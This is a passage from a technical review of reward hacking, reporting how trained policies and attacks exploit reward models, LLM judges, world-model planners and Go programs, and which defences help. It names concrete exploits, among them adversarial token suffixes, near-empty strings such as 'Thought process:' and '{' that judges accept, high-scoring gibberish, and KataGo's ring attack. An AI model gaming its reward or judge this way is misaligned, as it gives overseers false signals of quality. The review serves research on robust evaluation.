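All of these measurements use a better model's score in place of true quality. Suppose the training judge's score is $g + e_p$ and the gold judge's is $g + e_j$, where $g$ is the true quality and the other terms are the judges' errors. The gap between the scores is $e_p - e_j$, which does not depend on $g$. It can widen while answers improve, or stay the same while they get worse if both judges make the same mistake. For this reason Yang and colleagues decline to interpret the size of the gap. The 29-point gap at the start of their medical divergence may only mean that Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a stricter grader than GPT-4o-mini.

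Yang and colleagues rely instead on the shape of the gold curve. A constant bias in the judge would shift the whole curve up or down, so it could not make the score rise and then fall. But the bias may change as the policy changes, and by the end of the science run every answer from the policy without dropout had reached the length limit. The 22-point fall overstates the real decline if the gold judge penalizes long, repetitive answers more than a scientist would, and understates it if the judge penalizes them less. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot rule out a changing bias. They point to other evidence that the decline is real, such as the repeated headers and placeholder lists in the late answers.

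Wang and colleagues' measurement has a different limit. Qwen3.5-27B produces both the clean score and the training reward, so any biases it already had count as quality, and only the planted bias can be detected as hacking.

Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges with medical and science experts, who marked about 3,200 criteria in each field as met or not met. Each judge received a score out of 100 for agreement with the experts, with both kinds of verdict weighted equally. The three reference judges scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The strong training judge scored in the same range, with 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, even though the reference panel found 15% to 28% of its new credits to be wrong. The weak judge scored about 4 to 6 points lower but was far easier to exploit. Agreement with experts on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to how easily a policy can exploit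 a judge during training. The answers came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not from policies trained against a judge, so we can't tell from this test whether the panel is right about answers from such policies.

The gold score can be wrong, as a small example from Gao and colleagues' 2022 paper shows. They printed the answers that best-of-n chose for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" as the number of draws increased. With 10 draws it chose "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With 100 it chose an answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34. With 30,000 it chose a pothole that damages passing vehicles, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge.

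## Testing reward models with gradient and reinforcement-learning attacks

Developers usually choose a reward model or judge by its benchmark accuracy or its agreement with people, but these measures can be misleading. Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge agreed with experts nearly as well as their strong one but was much easier to exploit. Robustness researchers had similar trouble with defences for image classifiers, and responded by attacking each defence with a method designed to beat it.

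### What a benchmark leaves out

A reward model benchmark is a fixed set of prompts, each with a good response and one or more bad ones. The score is the share of prompts on which the model ranks the good response first. These responses predate any policy training against the model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that accurate predictions on them do not guarantee good behaviour on the different distribution that an optimized policy produces.

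How much a benchmark guarantees depends on the optimizer. Suppose an evaluator badly overrates 1% of the starting policy's outputs. Best-of-16 can make any output at most 16 times as likely, so at most 16% of its choices are badly overrated. With best-of-100 the limit reaches 100%, so all of its choices could be badly overrated. Reinforcement learning has no such limit on how much more likely an output can become. A benchmark with a few thousand responses will also usually miss one-in-a-million errors.

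*RewardBench 2* (2025) compares reward models' benchmark scores with the quality of policies optimized against them. In one group of nine strong reward models, scores on the paper's benchmark ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, but the policies trained by reinforcement learning all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The best of these policies came from the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score. Across the nine models, benchmark scores had a correlation of about 0.7 with best-of-n results and about −0.3 with reinforcement learning results. However, half of that 0.7 comes from the single worst model, and the reinforcement learning results may be so close together because the runs optimized the policies too weakly to separate the reward models. Across all the models in the paper, benchmark scores have some correlation with training results.

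### Adaptive testing

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues write in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that other researchers quickly refute most papers proposing a defence against adversarial examples, largely because defences are hard to test properly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes an adaptive attack as one designed after the defender has completely specified the defence, and restricted only by the threat model (the agreed list of what an attacker may do). If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker may adapt the attack again.

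The same paper recommends judging each input by the attack that works best on it. Suppose two attacks each fool a classifier on half of the images, and the halves don't overlap. Each attack alone leaves the classifier with 50% accuracy, but an attacker who picks the right attack for each image reduces its accuracy to 0%.

A defence can also look strong because the attack was weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) treats a test against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence as a sanity check at most. If an adaptive attack, one designed for the defence, does hardly better, the paper calls this a red flag, because the attack was probably badly designed. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports that AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, fooled the defended classifier on at most 52% of images from a set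 of small photographs, while an adaptive attack succeeded on more than 85%. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) finds a similar problem with chatbots, where many academic tests of defences still use attacks that do not adapt.

The threat model for an evaluator is whatever the optimizer will be free to do. The closest equivalent of an adaptive attack is to optimize against the finished evaluator at least as hard as the real training run will, then grade the results with a measure the optimizer has no access to. Testing on a fixed list of known bad answers is like testing a defence against an attacker who doesn't know about it. The test result no longer applies if the developer retrains the evaluator.

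### Three attacks on process reward models

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested open process reward models under increasing pressure. They used the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Skywork-o1-Open-PRM and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. The Skywork models were trained to estimate the chance of eventual success, so the researchers used the last step's score for the whole solution. The Qwen model was trained to identify the first mistake, so they used the lowest step score.

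The first attack used fixed edits written by GPT-4o and covered only the two larger models. Four kinds of edit (rewording, lengthening, shortening and reordering) left the mathematics intact and changed scores by an average of only −0.01 to −0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Four other kinds damaged the solution or its match with the question. Inserting an unsupported assumption lowered Qwen's score by 0.78 on average, but Skywork's by only 0.15. Changing the numbers in the question lowered Qwen's score by 0.85 and Skywork's by 0.45.

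The results for swapping in an unrelated question are inconsistent. According to the text, Skywork penalizes the mismatch heavily while Qwen barely does, but the average drop in the summary statistics is larger for Qwen (0.32) than for Skywork (0.20). A developer would probably have chosen Qwen based on the tests with inserted assumptions and changed numbers.

In the second attack, the researchers used the reward model's gradients to search for a short sequence of tokens, $e$, that raises the score of solutions already known to be flawed:

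$$\max_{e}\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(q,\tau)\in B} R(q,\, \tau \oplus e)$$

Here $B$ is a batch of questions $q$ with flawed solutions $\tau$, $R$ is the score, and $\tau \oplus e$ is the solution with the tokens added. The same tokens have to work for the whole batch. The researchers found the tokens using flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, then tried them on solutions to 2025 problems.

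In the third attack, they trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on the 2024 problems with GRPO, using the reward model's score as the only reward. The table gives the results of the second attack, with 100 added tokens, and of the third.

| Reward model | Score on 2024 solutions, without and with tokens | Score on 2025 solutions, without and with tokens | Reinforcement learning |
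|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion | 0.237, 0.954 | 0.305, 0.924 | Score above 0.8, accuracy at most 3–4% |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 0.287, 0.346 | 0.320, 0.377 | Not run |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.658, 0.437 | 0.287, 0.245 | Score of 1.0, accuracy 0% |

The small Skywork model gave flawed reasoning almost full marks once the tokens found by the search were added, and the same tokens also worked on problems that the search had not used. They were mostly mathematical connectives, such as "Therefore", and formatting. A single token raised the score only from 0.237 to 0.289. Replacing that token with an arbitrary vector raised the score substantially, so restricting attacks to real tokens gives some protection against very short ones.

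The resistance of the two larger models is harder to interpret. Tiwari and colleagues attribute it to Skywork's size and Qwen's use of the lowest step score. But the search against Qwen may have failed, since it was meant to raise the score and instead finished at 0.437, well below the 0.658 that the solutions scored with no added tokens. On the larger Skywork model, 100 tokens did slightly worse than 50. Robustness researchers would treat both results as warning signs about the attack. The experiment also used only eight solutions for the search and eight for the transfer test.

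A policy trained with reinforcement learning against the Qwen reward model was earning a perfect score within 100 training steps by answering every problem with only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The reward depends on the lowest step score, which is high because the sentence contains no mistake. The token attack had to keep a flawed solution, a payload in the terms of Gilmer and colleagues, and raise the score of its worst step, while the policy could drop the solution.

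Using the lowest step score as the reward probably also made the collapse easy to find. If removing a step leaves the other scores unchanged, the minimum can only rise or stay the same, so shortening a flawed solution tends to raise the reward. A policy can therefore keep removing steps until only one harmless sentence remains.

The policy trained on the small Skywork model kept writing elaborate solutions, and its score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8. The paper's abstract reports scores above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, but this combines the two runs, since the Skywork policy is described as passing 0.8 and the Qwen policy solved nothing. Accuracy was near zero throughout because the problems were far too hard for a policy of this size, so neither result shows that training destroyed much ability. The runs do show that the score can climb almost to its maximum without a corresponding gain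 in accuracy.

Tiwari and colleagues tested what the Skywork policy had learned by rewording its solutions to the 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The untrained policy averaged 0.246, the trained policy 0.641, and the reworded solutions 0.472, so rewording removed 43% of the gain (0.169 of 0.395). The researchers attribute that share to style and the remaining 57% to content. However, accuracy on the training problems had stayed near zero, so little of the 57% is likely to be correct reasoning.

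This result also shows a gap in the first attack. Rewording ordinary solutions lowered the larger Skywork model's score by 0.02 on average, which suggested that style barely affected the score. Rewording a trained policy's solutions lowered the smaller model's score eight times as much. The comparison mixes two sizes of reward model, but it is consistent with the policy having found phrasings that raise the score and seldom appear in ordinary solutions.

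### High-scoring gibberish

A search that needs only a reward model's scores works even when the model's weights are secret. Zhang and colleagues found their high-scoring gibberish this way, fooling the reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2. Earlier work such as Adv-RM, which also trains an attacker by reinforcement learning, uses only readable text.

Scrambling the attacker's tokens rarely fooled the reward model before training. The scrambled responses averaged −18.15, lower than random tokens, and only 9 of 800 scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Training on the scores raised the average by about 62 points. Asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the trained attacker produced repeated programming terms such as "BrowserAnimationModule" mixed with fragments of several languages. The reward model scored this at +43.75 and GPT-5's story at +30.63.

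The same method worked on a sister reward model built on Qwen. With two ways of scrambling, gibberish scored an average of +16.86 and +14.81, while GPT-5's answers averaged +8.12. The weakness is therefore not confined to one underlying language model, though both reward models come from the same developer.

A tester could easily miss an exploit that works only at certain lengths. Zhang and colleagues truncated responses from one of the scrambling methods at 256-token intervals and scored each version. Every version of up to 1,792 tokens scored below the GPT-5 average. Between 1,792 and 2,048 tokens, the score jumped from about +7 to above +30. The attacker was trained with a maximum length of 2,048 tokens and was not rewarded for making truncated responses score well, so other exploits may exist at other lengths.

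These results show the worst that a deliberately widened search can find without a KL penalty. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) studied conditions closer to normal training. They trained policies to summarize Reddit posts, varied the strength of the KL penalty to optimize the policies to different degrees, and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions became anti-correlated with human preference.

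The most heavily optimized policy used the same template for posts about a broken fridge, a roommate and a job search. Each output was a run-on complaint with the phrase "despite tried reasonable compromise", a string of question marks, some swearing and a plea for help. Stiennon and colleagues note that these outputs still convey the rough gist of each post, though people sometimes call them gibberish. The policy had started from ordinary prose and still wrote a broken version of English, unlike the code fragments that Zhang and colleagues found.

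Reward models from the same project did well on fixed edits. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the original 92.9% of the time. The over-optimized policy had exploited an earlier model of the same size, so the two results aren't for exactly the same evaluator.

### Near-empty answers that pass LLM judges

LLM judges make a cruder error that anyone can exploit without a search once it is known. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found it when a training run collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared the policy's response to a question with a reference answer and replied yes or no on whether they matched. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, usually openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:" with no solution after them, and the judge kept accepting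 them.

The researchers then gave a range of judges ten such strings, including a blank space and a colon, as responses to five sets of questions. None of the strings contains an answer, so every acceptance is an error. The table compares the acceptance rates with each judge's accuracy on VerifyBench, a benchmark of ordinary responses labelled by people.

| Judge | VerifyBench accuracy (%) | Average acceptance of empty answers (%) | Highest acceptance for one string on one question set (%) |
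|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 95.7 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3 | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 94.2 | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 92.5 | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1 | 12.6 | 31.0 |

GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B are almost equally accurate, but Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty answers more than four times as often. The least accurate judge in the table had the lowest worst-case rate of accepting them. Claude 4 Sonnet did worst on a blank space, which it accepted as correct on 57.7% of the questions in one mathematics set.

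Obvious fixes had mixed results. Zhao and colleagues asked judges to reason before deciding and took a majority vote over five attempts. Average acceptance fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. Removing the question from the judge's prompt, leaving only the response and the reference to compare, cut the larger model's acceptance on school arithmetic from 87.6% to zero. But judges need the question for many tasks outside mathematics.

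The researchers also retrained a 7-billion-parameter judge on its ordinary training data plus 20,000 opening sentences labelled as invalid answers. The retrained judge accepted each of the ten strings at most 2.9% of the time on every question set and scored 94.5% on VerifyBench. The ten strings were not in the new training data, so the judge had learned more than a list of strings to reject. But because the test used fixed strings, it doesn't show what a policy would find if it trained against the retrained judge.

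### Which flaw a policy finds first

An audit with fixed strings can predict training results better if it also measures the policy. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, start from the fact that training can reinforce a trick only when the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. They call the product of the two rates the trick's exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

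Here $\hat{p}$ is how often the starting policy produces the trick, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is how often the judge accepts it as correct. If the policy answers with only "{" 4% of the time and the judge accepts that answer 63% of the time, a training step with 256 responses rewards it about 6.5 times.

Lyu and colleagues tested this with 14 kinds of empty or deceptive answer, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and seven judges. Only 19 of the untrained policy's 174,760 responses were of any of these kinds, so even a judge that accepted everything would have rewarded them fewer than 0.03 times per step. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the policy to produce each kind at a chosen rate before reinforcement learning began.

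A trick took over in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first trick to take over had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. Lyu and colleagues measured how well each quantity separated exploited tricks from unexploited ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Exposure scored 0.974, the acceptance rate alone 0.937, and the judge's accuracy on ordinary answers 0.379. This comparison puts accuracy at a disadvantage, because each judge has a single accuracy, which cannot rank that judge's tricks. Still, a score below 0.5 means that the more accurate judges tended to be the ones exploited. One judge with an accuracy of 0.979 was exploited in all three of its runs on hard prompts, while the model it was built from, with an accuracy of 0.933, was exploited in one.

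All of the takeovers happened on hard prompts. Because GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, an accepted trick gains little where most of the group has already passed. For a group of eight in which the judge accepts a share $q$, each accepted response receives an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

With a fifth of the responses accepted, this is about 1.9, and with 64% accepted, it is about 0.7. A test on easy prompts would therefore have made these judges look safe. The competition problems in the process reward model experiments are an extreme case of hard prompts, since that policy could get almost no reward by solving them.

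The policy had been rewarded for a trick between 234 and 804 times before that trick took over. If the reward rate stayed at the untrained policy's level, reaching 234 rewards would take more than 8,000 steps, and these runs lasted 300. That may explain why no trick took over in the runs without planted tricks, and it means a short trial is weak evidence about a long one. The experiment covers one small policy on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and larger policies may find tricks outside the 14 groups.

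Newer judges are not always better. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted "{" on 84.7% of the audit problems but almost none of the other strings. Qwen3.8-27B, also released in 2026, accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% and "True" on 0.4%, and always rejected the other strings.

Exposure predicts only which trick takes over first. In three of the six runs with just two planted tricks, the second had replaced the first by step 300, because the judge accepted it more often and the policy was still producing it. Lyu and colleagues also repeated two runs with a rule blocking the trick that had originally won, as a developer might patch a known loophole. Another trick took over in both runs, and the rule delayed the first takeover by 10 steps in one and 20 in the other.

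## Planners, design optimizers and image generators

Judging a chatbot's answer usually takes a person or a stronger model, and either can be wrong. The outputs of some other optimizers are much easier to check. A simulator can carry out a robot's plan, and the rules of Go decide who won a game. Researchers can therefore study how a learned evaluator performs under optimization with little doubt about the gold reward.

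### Plans that work only in the model

A world model is a network that predicts the next state of an environment from the current state and an action. A planner uses it to search for actions with good predicted outcomes, and can end up choosing actions whose outcomes the model predicts wrongly. *World Models* (2018) describes an agent that trained inside a learned model of a video game and discovered how to extinguish fireballs in flight. The trick worked because the model did not always reproduce the game's rules. Having the model predict a range of possible futures instead of a single one made such tricks harder to find.

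Many recent planners receive a picture of the goal and search for actions that lead there. An encoder turns each camera image into a list of numbers $z$, the world model $f_\theta$ predicts how $z$ changes, and the planner solves

$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_H} \;\|\hat z_{H+1} - z_{\text{goal}}\|^2, \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = f_\theta(\hat z_t, a_t)$$

The planner minimizes a proxy, the predicted distance to the goal, which is called the cost. A common planner, the cross-entropy method (CEM), draws 300 action sequences at random, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and draws the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those 30. After 30 rounds it returns the mean of the final distribution. A single round resembles best-of-n, but each round starts where the last one finished, so the search can move far from its starting point, as reinforcement learning does.

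Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, ran CEM's plan in a simulator after every round. On the Wall task, in which an agent must go through a door into another room, the plans solved 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling while the true cost rose. The researchers also counted the problems that a planner solved after some round but failed with its final plan. The table gives results for five of their 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. MPPI is another sampling planner.

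| Planner | Task | World model | Share of solved problems that the final plan lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPPI | Wall | DINO-WM | 68% (75 of 111) |
| CEM | Wall | DINO-WM | 52% (64 of 122) |
| CEM | Reacher | LeWM | 47% (64 of 137) |
| CEM | Cube | LeWM | 16% (25 of 152) |
| CEM | PointMaze | DINO-WM | 0% (none of 50) |

Seven of the 13 planners lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the rest lost at most 8%. These percentages probably overstate the damage. On Wall, CEM solved 122 problems after at least one round but never more than about 83 after any single round, so some of the successes it lost may have been lucky. Its net loss from its best round to its last was about 25 problems. Still, the search favored plans that failed. In all 61 Wall problems where Tian and colleagues could compare a failed plan with a successful one, the failed plan had the lower predicted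 cost.

Planners that follow the world model's gradient can do even worse. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, measured the true cost minus the predicted cost, which is the evaluator's error $e$ from earlier. On PointMaze, gradient descent lowered the predicted cost without lowering the true cost, while CEM had almost no gap between the two. They suggested that sampling is more robust to model error. The PointMaze row in the table is consistent with this, but the Wall rows show that this robustness doesn't extend to every task.

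### Checking a plan against its own prediction

To prevent unusual actions, Tian and colleagues limited every action to the range in the training data, which raised success on Wall from 39% to 52%. On Cube, where a robot arm moves a block, only 3% of the actions had been outside that range, and the planner still lost 16% of the problems it had solved. It had combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted.

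Detecting the bad plans didn't work either. The researchers tried several scores, including measures of how unusual the predicted states were. None did better than 0.63 at telling failing plans from working ones on Wall or Cube, where guessing gives 0.5. A planner searches for a predicted future that resembles reaching the goal, so the prediction looks normal whether or not the plan works.

Their own fix checks whether a plan's actions agree with its predicted states. They train a small second network to estimate the action between two consecutive states, and the planner penalizes a plan when this estimate differs from the planned action. These world models predict one state for every five actions, and many sets of five actions lead to the same place, so the network estimates only the sum of the five.

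With this check, CEM solved 76% of the Wall problems after all 30 rounds, up from 39%. MPPI on a third world model, JEPA-WM, went from 56% to 94%. The planner minimizes the check's penalty along with the predicted cost, so the test already includes a search against the check. A longer search, or one that uses gradients, might still find errors that this one missed. On Wall, the failures came from position labels in the training recordings that disagreed with the images. A model fine-tuned on corrected labels reached 82%, so the check achieved most of the gain from correcting the labels.

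### Long plans and uncertainty penalties

World models are usually trained to predict one step ahead, and a planner chains these predictions together. Suppose that each prediction adds an error of 0.01 and also multiplies the existing error by 1.2. After $H$ steps the error is

$$0.01 \times \frac{1.2^H - 1}{1.2 - 1}$$

which is 0.07 after 5 steps and 4.7 after 25. With a multiplier of 0.8, the error would never exceed 0.05. How fast errors grow therefore depends on the environment and the model, but a longer plan also gives the planner more actions to combine, and so more chances to find a combination that the model gets wrong. *PROWL* (2026) looks for these growing errors deliberately. It trains an adversarial policy to find action sequences that the world model predicts badly, with a KL limit to keep them realistic, and then trains the world model on them.

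A planner can also carry out just its first few actions, observe the result and plan again. CEM solved 64% of the Cube problems with one plan and 70% with replanning, and adding Tian and colleagues' check to replanning raised this to 81%. *Back on Track* (2026) describes a planner that corrects a robot's existing policy. It makes short plans and samples candidate actions near the one the policy would have taken. *CriticJEPA* (2026) argues for using world models mainly to judge plans from other sources, with short corrections afterward. If the planner just picks the best of $n$ proposals, the best-of-n limit applies, so no plan becomes more than $n$ times as likely as it was before selection.

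Uncertainty penalties let the planner search more widely but lower a plan's score where the model may be wrong. Let $J(a)$ be the true value of plan $a$, $\hat J(a)$ the predicted value, and $u(a)$ a number at least as large as the prediction error. If the planner picks the plan $a^*$ with the highest $\hat J(a) - u(a)$, then for every other plan $b$

$$J(a^*) \;\ge\; \hat J(a^*) - u(a^*) \;\ge\; \hat J(b) - u(b) \;\ge\; J(b) - 2u(b)$$

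The chosen plan can therefore be at most slightly worse than any plan whose outcome the model predicts accurately. In practice nobody knows $u$. Developers often train several world models and use their disagreement instead, which works only if the models make different mistakes. Several models trained on the Wall recordings would probably have learned the same wrong positions, so the penalty would have stayed low where it was needed.

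Agrawal and colleagues tried two ways of correcting the world model. In the first, they ran the planner's actions in a simulator and trained the model on the true results. This gave every planned sequence a correct label but did not improve gradient-based planning. In the second, they slightly changed recorded states and actions in the direction that most increased the model's error, and trained the model to predict the original next state. That label is only approximately right, since a different action leads to a slightly different state, but gradient-based planning then matched or beat CEM in a tenth of the time. They attribute the difference to smoothness, because adversarial training smoothed the objective that the planner minimizes and the simulator data barely did.

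### A bad Go player that beats KataGo

Go programs also plan with a learned evaluator. KataGo has a policy network that proposes moves and a value network that estimates the chance of winning from a position. Its tree search repeatedly follows promising moves to a new position, evaluates it with the value network, and uses the result to update its estimates for the moves that led there. Each pass is called a visit, and a few hundred visits per move are enough for superhuman play.

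Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent learned from the results of real games. When planning, it predicted KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's network, but it had no access to the weights. It started from random play against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

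The first successful opponent won by getting KataGo to end the game too soon. It was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stops KataGo from passing early. This strategy failed in every game against the patched program, so they ran the training again against that version.

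The new opponent, trained with about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, found a different weakness. It sets up a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround the group with a ring of stones, and then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo could easily save the ring in time, but it usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The opponent is otherwise a weak player, and it ranked at about novice level on a public Go server.

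It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching with 4,096 visits per move, 82% of 50 games at 1 million visits, and 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, a setting at which each move takes more than an hour on good consumer hardware. An appendix gives 76.7% for 10 million visits, which must come from a different number of games. The two figures are compatible because the samples are so small.

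### Why more search did not help

The result at 10 million visits was a surprise. The researchers had chosen Go because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, according to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) by FAR.AI, a safety research organization where several of them worked. Go programs constantly train against an opponent, and search becomes perfect with unlimited time.

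A search that stops early relies on the value network's estimate of every position where it stops. If the network rates the ring as safe until just before the capture, nearly all of those estimates share the same error, and averaging them doesn't remove it. The search corrects the error only once it reaches positions close enough to the capture for the network to evaluate them correctly. The network's estimates also determine where the search looks, so the search may spend few visits on the moves that would expose the danger.

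Wang and colleagues tested this on ten games that KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had lost to an early version of their opponent. A Go expert on the team found the last position in each game from which KataGo could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten positions, so more search helps against a fixed attack.

But the opponent also changes with training. In 25 games won by the opponent's early version, the capture came on average 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win. In 25 games won by the fully trained version against 10 million visits, it came 8.4 moves after. If a search had to consider five plausible moves at each turn, looking two moves further would take 25 times as many visits. Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost with a million visits per move. It chose a losing move in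 all five.

The weakness extends to other Go programs and doesn't depend on one sequence of moves. Without training against either program, the opponent won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both of which normally beat top professionals. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the game records and won 14 of 15 games against a highly ranked KataGo bot. Unlike the gibberish that fools a reward model, the attack is a strategy that people can understand, explain and use.

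### Three failed defences

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from hand-written positions in which the attack was under way. The original opponent soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues trained it further against the new network, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences:

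- Positions written by hand. These were KataGo's own later networks, for which the developer had raised the share of such training games to a few tenths of a percent.
- Nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, the researchers first trained KataGo against the latest opponent and then trained the opponent against the improved KataGo.
- A different architecture. They replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small local patches, with a vision transformer, and trained it by self-play to about the level of top human players.

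All three lost to newly trained opponents:

| Defence | New attack | Visits per move for the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions (December 2023 network) | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions (December 2023 network) | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions (May 2024 network) | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
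| Nine rounds | Final opponent from the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | New opponent, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

After each of the nine rounds of training, KataGo beat the opponent it had just trained against in more than 95% of games, and it could usually beat all the earlier ones too. But the next opponent could win with only a slightly different ring. A person would hardly notice the change and could defend against either version just as easily.

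The defences did increase the computation needed for attacks. The separately trained opponent in the table won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Producing the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to withstand them, so Tseng and colleagues suggest that attacks requiring less computation would allow many more rounds. They think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely, but their results don't show how large it would have to be. Nine rounds were far too few, even for a game with simple rules and readily available, correct labels.

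### Designing against a predictor

Engineers also optimize physical objects against learned evaluators. They might have measurements for several thousand proteins or robot bodies, fit a network $\hat f_\theta$ that predicts the measurement from the design, and then change a design step by step to raise the prediction. Most possible designs are useless or invalid, and the network was trained only on designs that somebody chose to test, so the search tends to leave the region where the predictions are reliable. Checking a new design gives a correct label but is expensive, because it may mean building a robot or synthesizing a protein.

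Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, search for the overrated designs during training and lower their scores:

1. Take a measured design $x_0$ with measured value $y$.
2. Follow the gradient of the current network for 50 steps, changing the design to raise its predicted value. Call the result $x_T$.
3. Update the network to predict $y$ for $x_0$ while lowering its prediction for $x_T$ and raising its prediction for $x_0$.
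4. Repeat with another measured design and the updated network.
5. When training is over, start from the best measured design and follow the gradient for 50 steps.

Step 3 lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f_\theta(x_0) - y)^2\big] + \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\hat f_\theta(x_T)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\hat f_\theta(x_0)\big]\Big)$$

The method needs no measurement of $x_T$, so it avoids the label problem that adversarial training for evaluators usually runs into. It assumes that whatever the search finds is overrated and lowers its score, even when the design is excellent, which is why the method is called conservative. The term that raises the prediction for $x_0$ keeps the network from underrating everything, but it also pushes up the scores of measured designs. If a measured design's score depended only on the terms that contain it, the network would settle at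 $y + \alpha/2$, which is too high.

The term for $x_T$ has no minimum, so a large $\alpha$ could push the scores of searched designs down indefinitely. Trabucco and colleagues therefore adjust $\alpha$ during training, raising it while the searched designs outscore the measured ones by more than a fixed margin and lowering it otherwise. They prove that with a large enough $\alpha$, and under assumptions such as a smooth true function, the predictions for searched designs are on average no higher than the true values, though the model can still overrate individual designs.

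The proof covers designs within 50 gradient steps of a measured one, and the final search takes the same number of steps. The step limit is in effect an input limit, which a policy generating free text doesn't have.

### What the benchmark shows

The researchers compared methods on seven benchmark tasks. The table gives results for three kinds of evaluator without the conservative terms, all searched by following the gradient. It also gives the best design in the training data for comparison.

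| Task | How the benchmark scores a design | Best measured design | One network | Average of several | Lowest of several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot body (Ant) | Exactly | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.445 | 0.479 |
| Robot body (D'Kitty) | Exactly | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.892 | 0.889 |
| Robot controller (Hopper) | Exactly | 1.0 | 1.035 | 1.586 | 1.391 |
| Superconductor | Learned model | 0.399 | 0.518 | 0.499 | 0.506 |
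| Fluorescent protein | Learned model | 0.789 | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.864 |
| DNA, 8 letters | Exactly | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.986 | 0.984 |
| DNA, 50 letters | Learned model | 0.593 | 0.695 | 0.693 | 0.696 |

Unprotected search did serious harm on one task, Ant, where it started from the best measured design and ended with one about half as good. Using several networks helped there, but the result was still worse than the starting design. Taking the networks' lowest prediction, which is more cautious than averaging them, gave better results on Ant but worse results on Hopper.

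Conservative models had the highest average score, 0.985 on a normalized scale, compared with 0.852 for the average of several networks and 0.750 for a single network. They did best on three of the four continuous design tasks and were the only method to improve on the best measured design in all seven tasks. On the protein and DNA tasks, they scored 0.864, 0.945 and 0.699, and did no better overall than the unprotected network.

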